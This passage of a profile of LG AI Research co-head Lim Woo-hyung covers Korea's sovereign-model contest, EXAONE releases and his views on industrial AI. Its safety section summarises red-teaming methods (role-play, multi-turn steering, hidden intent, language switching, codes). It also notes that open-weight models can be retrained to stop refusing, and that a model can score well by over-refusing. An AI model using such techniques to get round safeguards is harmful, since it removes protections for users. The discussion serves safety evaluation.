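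The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with all four teams in advance and that none had objected. On 27 August it published the teams' scores in each category, which Motif had demanded and the other teams had accepted. Bae said the same day that the government would reconsider how it judged the contest, because methods drawn up a year and a half earlier might no longer suit such a fast-moving field (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). Motif was not readmitted, and the same three teams were still competing in November.

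The choice of judges came up in parliament too. Five of the eight judges who picked Motif for the vacant place had judged an earlier round, and three of those five had judged the January stage that LG won, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. The head of the agency responsible said he would review the repeat appointments.

### The third stage

On 9 November 2026 LG AI Research presented its next model, K-EXAONE 2.5, which is the August model with eight more weeks of training, and made it free to use through an online interface. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it scored 78.0, compared with 75.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 79.0 for GLM 5.3, two Chinese models. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, it scored 59.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 58.4. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026) reports these figures, which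 come from LG's own tests. "Flash" usually marks the lighter model in a family, so DeepSeek probably had a stronger one.

LG's headline claim was that a combined score on 24 measures had risen by more than 70%. In July the laboratory had reported an average of 70.1 on 24 benchmarks. A 70% increase on that would be about 119, which is impossible if the scale ends at 100, so LG must have used different tests or combined them differently. If the individual scores are accurate, eight weeks of extra training still greatly improved the model without changing its design. That fits the critics' view in August that LG had neglected the later phases of training.

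Lim said the laboratory was concentrating on the third-stage model and aimed to complete an EXAONE with frontier-level performance by January 2027. The minister, Bae, had a lower target. He told parliament in October that the third stage should produce models close to the open ones in use around the world, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*. The third stage was still under way in early December 2026.

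Winning the competition may also be worth less than it once seemed. The government is planning a separate "frontier AI" programme of 16 trillion won (roughly 11 billion US dollars), 5 trillion of it public money, and at first considered giving the work to the competition's two winners. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, reported that Bae said on 23 October that the ministry had dropped this idea and would hold a new call for applicants. LG would therefore have to apply again even if it won. The new programme would provide more than 10,000 processors, about ten times what each team gets now, and Bae thought an automatic award would look like favouritism towards particular companies.

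### The November 2026 appointments

By then the competition had extended to staff. In August LG AI Research asked a court to bar two former staff members from their new jobs: a researcher who had left for Upstage and an executive who had joined the telecoms company KT. The court rejected the request about the researcher at first instance. *LG AI연구원, 엑사원·피지컬 AI 전문가 임원 발탁…인재 확보전 대응* (장, 2026) also reported that the laboratory had sounded out researchers at other companies about joining the EXAONE team. Lim runs the Korean organisation, but there is no public evidence that he took part in any of these decisions.

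On 19 November LG announced its executive appointments for 2027. It promoted two people at the laboratory to the *sangmu* grade: Kim Ireun (김이른), who had become head of the EXAONE Lab earlier in the year, and Kang Byung-jun (강병준) of the Physical Intelligence Lab, which works on AI for robots and machinery. Nam Ju-hyun (남주현) moved from the battery maker LG Energy Solution to take charge of personnel. LG also chose Ha Beom-jong (하범종) as the new chief executive of the LG Management Development Institute, the company the laboratory belongs to, according to 박 (2026), in *하범종 LG 사장, LG경영개발원장 내정…그룹 감사·경영진단 총괄*.

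Neither Lim nor Lee Honglak is among the people named. Korean companies use these announcements to report promotions, transfers and replacements, so both men almost certainly remained co-heads, and Lim's rank did not change in this round.

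## Public positions on industrial AI, control, open release and safety

Since July 2025 Lim has spoken publicly mainly about how companies should use AI, and much less about its dangers. The fullest statement on safety under his name is a letter he co-signed with Lee Honglak, so the wording may not be his.

### Expert AI

Lim thinks AI creates value when it solves specialists' problems in a particular industry, and he calls such AI "expert AI" (전문가 AI). In a keynote at the Korea Electronics Show on 21 October 2025, he said its aim was "making experts more professional, and ordinary people like experts", according to Asia Economy's *LG AI Research Chief* (2025). In June 2026 he told an industry forum that LG builds EXAONE as a foundation for expert AI, not simply to compete with ChatGPT or Gemini.

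In an interview that LG AI Research published after his appointment, he said that industry needs its own kind of AI because each industry has its own data formats and constraints, processes are not standardised, and a wrong prediction directly affects output, safety and profit. At the LG AI Talk Concert on 14 September 2026, he added that a useful system has to understand even the 1% of cases that are unusual, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 임우형 LG AI연구원장 "AI 경쟁, 성능만으론 안돼…전문가 AI로 승부수*.

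In a column for ETNews on 7 September 2026, Lim writes that how fast a company can adopt AI depends on data, not on the size or performance of the model. Some of that data, such as sensor readings, is already in computer systems. The rest exists only in people's heads, like the fine distinctions an experienced inspector makes or the hints a buyer picks up from the market. Somebody has to ask these people what they know, write it down and organise it.

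Lim says the most useful record a research laboratory can keep for AI is why an experiment failed, but scientists tend to keep only their good results. He wants companies to record the experimental conditions, intermediate measurements and abandoned designs, with the reason for abandoning each. Before that, they need electronic notebooks and one vocabulary for materials and processes across the company.

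The scheduler at LG Chem's plant supports Lim's position on unwritten knowledge, because its first schedules were unusable without the plant engineers' knowledge. It is weaker evidence that industry needs EXAONE, because the published version doesn't use a language model.

Broad training might make up for missing local data, which would let general models keep taking over specialised work. Two products LG presented at the September talk suggest that it can. EXAONE Tabular is a model for the tables of temperatures, pressures and test results that factories collect. LG trained it on more than 100 million tables so that it could make predictions in a new field without further training, and it came second overall on TabArena, a public ranking of such models. EXAONE Omni Inspect, which checks products by camera, is meant to handle a new product from images and a written instruction, whereas older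 inspection systems needed new data and weeks or months of retraining. If both work as described, a factory will need less data of its own than Lim's column implies, although neither includes the buyer's knowledge of the market.

Lim has also been inconsistent about model size. In September 2025 he told Asia Economy that the number of parameters would matter less than efficient models that are valuable to users. In August 2026 he was defending the size of K-EXAONE 2.0. At the September 2026 talk he promoted expert AI but also outlined K-EXAONE 3.0, which the laboratory wants to be a frontier-level model. The government competition partly explains this, because a team that ignores general performance risks elimination. A shortage of computing power also contributed. In the 2025 interview he and Lee called their computing infrastructure "absolutely insufficient" compared with what Chinese companies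 receive from the state, and proposed using field data and specialised models to get around the shortage.

Lim's latest version of this argument, in ETNews' *[ET시론] AI 도입, 깊이 고민하고 과감하게 실행하라* (2026), a column published on 30 November, is easier to defend. He writes that model performance is necessary but not sufficient, and that executives want to know which long-standing problem the technology has solved. He cites a warning from a conference held by the research firm Gartner that only one AI project in five succeeds. He still advises against waiting for certainty, because competitors will change how they work in the meantime.

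By that standard, LG is weakest on results. Lim's examples include a service that forecasts share prices four weeks ahead for about 8,000 companies, and a cancer project with Vanderbilt University Medical Center that aims to cut the time for an analysis from more than four weeks to about a day. The reports of his talks give no accuracy figure for the forecasts, and the one-day analysis is still a target.

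### Control over data and technology

At a forum of the Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association (KOSA) on 18 June 2026, Lim said that Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft were all approaching LG with much the same offer, under which LG would supply manufacturing data and they would develop the AI. Shin quotes him as saying, "We are considering how far we should collaborate and how much we should protect."

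He worried that know-how built up over decades could pass to the other company during model training. A model trained on a plant's records can learn which settings give good output, and whoever holds the model keeps some of that knowledge even after returning the records. Unless the contract forbids it, the developer could use the same model for the plant's competitors.

From this he drew a definition of sovereign AI: a country needs a secure position in the supply chain and enough control to take the technology further when it wants to, but it does not have to build "everything from A to Z". 남 (2026), in *임우형 LG AI연구원장 "제조 데이터, AI 핵심 자산"…소버린 AI로 통제권 확보해야*, described this as a pragmatic form of sovereign AI. Nine months earlier, Lim had made a more cultural argument, telling Asia Economy that AI can affect daily work, shared norms and national culture, so South Korea must not become technologically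 dependent.

The definition is looser than the rule that eliminated Naver Cloud from the government's competition. It also suits LG, which buys its processors from Nvidia. But Lim did not keep to the definition in July 2026, when he promoted K-EXAONE 2.0 as entirely Korean work.

If control is what matters, a Korean manufacturer may not need a Korean model. It could download an open-weight model from China or the United States, train it further on its own servers and keep both the data and the result, without any foreign company seeing them. Lim could answer that the model's next version might come with a worse licence or not come at all, and his condition about taking the technology further seems to cover this. That is a much stronger reason for the country to keep people who can train large models than for any one factory to choose EXAONE.

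A Korean company that competes with an LG affiliate has as much reason to worry about giving its data to LG as to Google. In the coverage of the speech, Lim discussed only the foreign companies that might learn the know-how.

### Open release

In the September 2025 interview, the two heads said their ultimate goal was models that AI researchers around the world are "eager to use". They expected this to raise South Korea's standing and revive its AI industry. That November, at a forum held by the newspaper Edaily, Lim called for an open and fair ecosystem in which everyone could use AI and share in the growth, according to LG AI Research's yearly AI ethics report, *2025 LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서* (2026).

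The 32-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 4.0 passed 500,000 downloads in two weeks. By December 2025, the whole EXAONE series had reached 8.8 million downloads, and more than 300 models had been derived from it. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one team's servers can fetch the same files many times. The derived models are better evidence that other developers found EXAONE worth building on.

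LG released EXAONE 4.0 for research and widened the licence to let schools and universities use it free of charge. This fits the goal of reaching researchers, but it helps the domestic industry much less. A start-up can study the model but needs different terms from LG before it can sell a product built on it.

The public descriptions of the two later models are less clear about commercial use. LG AI Research calls K-EXAONE an open-weight model without mentioning commercial terms, and Lim used the same label for EXAONE 4.5. The label does not establish whether companies may use either model commercially, or whether LG's terms have become more permissive since EXAONE 4.0.

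LG has found in its own work that such labels can be misleading. Its EXAONE Nexus system, one of the tools Lim presented in his October 2025 keynote, traces where training data came from. The laboratory used it to check 2,852 datasets with licences, such as MIT or Apache, that appear to allow commercial use. Only 605, about 21%, were usable for training a commercial model. Many of the rest contained text copied from websites without permission, or output from other companies' AI whose terms forbid using it to build a competitor.

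Lim and Lee promised popularity with researchers and a stronger Korean industry, but the terms of EXAONE 4.0 serve mainly the first goal. A research-only licence is still defensible, because training is expensive and a company that gives a model away for commercial use may be helping its rivals.

### The letter of February 2026

The ethics report opens with a letter dated 19 February 2026 and signed by both heads. They write that governments will keep moving between regulating AI and promoting it, and that companies should build safety and trust in advance rather than just react to each change. In the longer run, they expect some form of global governance to be inevitable because AI's effects cross borders.

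Lee and Lim also warn in the letter that AI takes enormous resources, so a few companies could end up with the technology, and everyone else would lose variety and independence. They give this as the reason LG develops its own foundation model. They add that LG's views on safety will have international influence only if its technology is world-class.

Several American laboratories have defended their work in similar terms. Critics reply to all of them that every company that joins the leaders to be heard on safety also adds to the competition that makes caution harder. In September 2026, when heads of large technology companies were calling for slower development, LG AI Research predicted that research would speed up instead, according to *AI에 브레이크?* (서, 2026). This was the laboratory's forecast and does not show what Lim personally wanted.

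### The risk taxonomy and the safety test

The main safety work behind the letter is K-AUT, short for Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy. It is a list of 226 risks in four domains:

- Universal human values (55 risks) covers threats to life, dignity and basic rights, such as encouraging self-harm. It draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
- Social safety (75) covers disinformation, help with crime, and stirring up religious or ideological conflict.
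- Korean sensitivity (60) covers matters such as relations with North Korea and false history about Dokdo, the islands that Japan also claims. Another country could replace this domain with its own.
- Future risk (36) covers newer dangers, including disabling human control of AI and getting around its safeguards.

Each risk has five criteria, and an answer that breaks any of them counts as inappropriate. LG argues that existing safety standards rest mostly on Western data and values, which is a fair reason to write a new standard.

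Staff and outside specialists then attacked LG's models in each of the 226 areas, a practice called red-teaming. They asked the models to play a role, led them towards harmful answers over many turns, hid bad intentions in harmless text, and switched between languages or used codes. LG added newly discovered risks to the taxonomy. It also trained the models on the successful attacks, showing them good answers and teaching them to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones.

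To measure the result, LG wrote a test called KGC-Safety. It has ten items for each risk, 2,260 in all. The table shows the scores of K-EXAONE, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two Chinese models, all open-weight.

| Model | Universal human values | Social safety | Korean sensitivity | Future risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 97.5 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.6 | 96.9 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
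| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 66.2 |

This is not the objective verification LG AI Research presents it as, because LG chose the risks, decided what counts as a bad answer, wrote the questions and trained its own model on attacks from the same 226 areas. Even if no test question appeared in the training data, K-EXAONE had been trained for this test and the other three models presumably had not. LG's previous model, EXAONE 4.0, scored 58.0 on the same test, below all four models in the table, and K-EXAONE scored 38 points higher about half a year later. Some of that increase is probably a real gain in safety and some is probably familiarity with LG's standard, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much is due to each.

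The lead over gpt-oss-120b is also narrow, at 3.6 points or roughly 80 questions. Nearly 60% of it comes from the Korean domain, and the two models tie on social safety. OpenAI's model arguably has the more impressive result, because it came that close even though OpenAI had no known part in writing the standard. The gap to the Chinese models is harder to dismiss, since it exceeds 20 points even on universal values, where knowledge of Korea should matter least.

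The test scores only the answers that each model in the table gives to questions, so a high score on future risk means that a model responds properly when someone asks about, say, disabling safeguards. It does not show how the model would behave as an agent with real tools. A model can score well by refusing too much, but LG does not report how often K-EXAONE refuses harmless questions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it to stop refusing.

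AI developers often write their own safety tests. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety tests, finds that measurement is fragmented and benchmark governance is weak. But South Korea now has outside testers, including the evaluation company Selectstar and the national AI Safety Institute (정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*). A comparison on questions that one of these testers wrote and kept secret would be much stronger evidence than the 96.1.

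### Ethics reviews

LG AI Research also reviews its own projects for risks. Since 2024 each team has had to describe its project, list what could go wrong, propose remedies, give each remedy a deadline and a person in charge, and check at the end whether the remedies were carried out. In 2025 teams reviewed about 60 projects and found 219 risks.

Data problems made up 60% of them, mainly unrepresentative data, copyright and careless preparation. Unclear responsibility between LG and its partners accounted for 14%, up from 8% the year before. Teams completed 82% of the remedies, compared with 81% in 2024. The completion rate was highest for data problems (about 85%) and lowest for problems affecting users and other people outside the project (70%). Remedies were left unfinished mainly because of delays or because the work carried over into the next project.

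These are useful checks on ordinary product risks, and LG deserves some credit for publishing the share it did not finish. But the teams assess themselves, so the 219 problems are only those they noticed and chose to record.

The letter promised to stay ahead of regulation, but staff interviewed in 2025 had mixed views of the review process. Nine employees took part in focus groups, and LG also questioned researchers who had carried out reviews. Many found the process useful, and one compared it to insurance. Others found the questions ambiguous, or asked whether LG was demanding more than the law requires. LG responded by giving high-risk projects a stricter review from 2026, in line with South Korea's AI Basic Act and the European Union's AI Act, and low-risk projects a shorter one. This may well focus effort where it matters most, but it also ties the reviews more closely to the legal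 categories that, according to the letter, companies should look beyond.

### Jobs and human direction

No public statement by Lim alone on catastrophic risk, on humans losing control of AI or on the AI Basic Act has come to light. The joint letter mentions the Act only to note that it took effect in January 2026. His November column quotes Gartner's warning about companies adopting AI, which was that risks are piling up exponentially.

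In his June 2026 speech, Lim said people once expected AI to replace simple, low-paid work, but many now think it will most affect highly paid office workers and professionals. In 남's stronger account, he said AI was already directly affecting finance, marketing, consulting and law. He cited the falling share prices of software companies as evidence, but those reflect investors' fears and don't measure job losses. He also predicted that factories running without lights or workers would be common by 2030.

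Lim told the forum that giving technology and society the right direction will remain the job of humans even if AI comes to do everything. He did not say how people would keep that role. In a factory, it might look like the arrangement he described in his September talk, in which people set the production targets and quality standards, and an AI "orchestrator" makes the plan and runs the robots, inspection equipment and production lines. Someone would still have to notice when the plan was wrong, which takes the kind of experience Lim wants companies to collect from their staff.

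Those staff face a problem similar to the one he described for LG. He warned companies to think carefully before handing their know-how to an AI developer that might no longer need them afterwards. An experienced inspector could reasonably hesitate too if an employer asked for the same thing. In his columns and speeches, Lim says little about what such workers should get in return.
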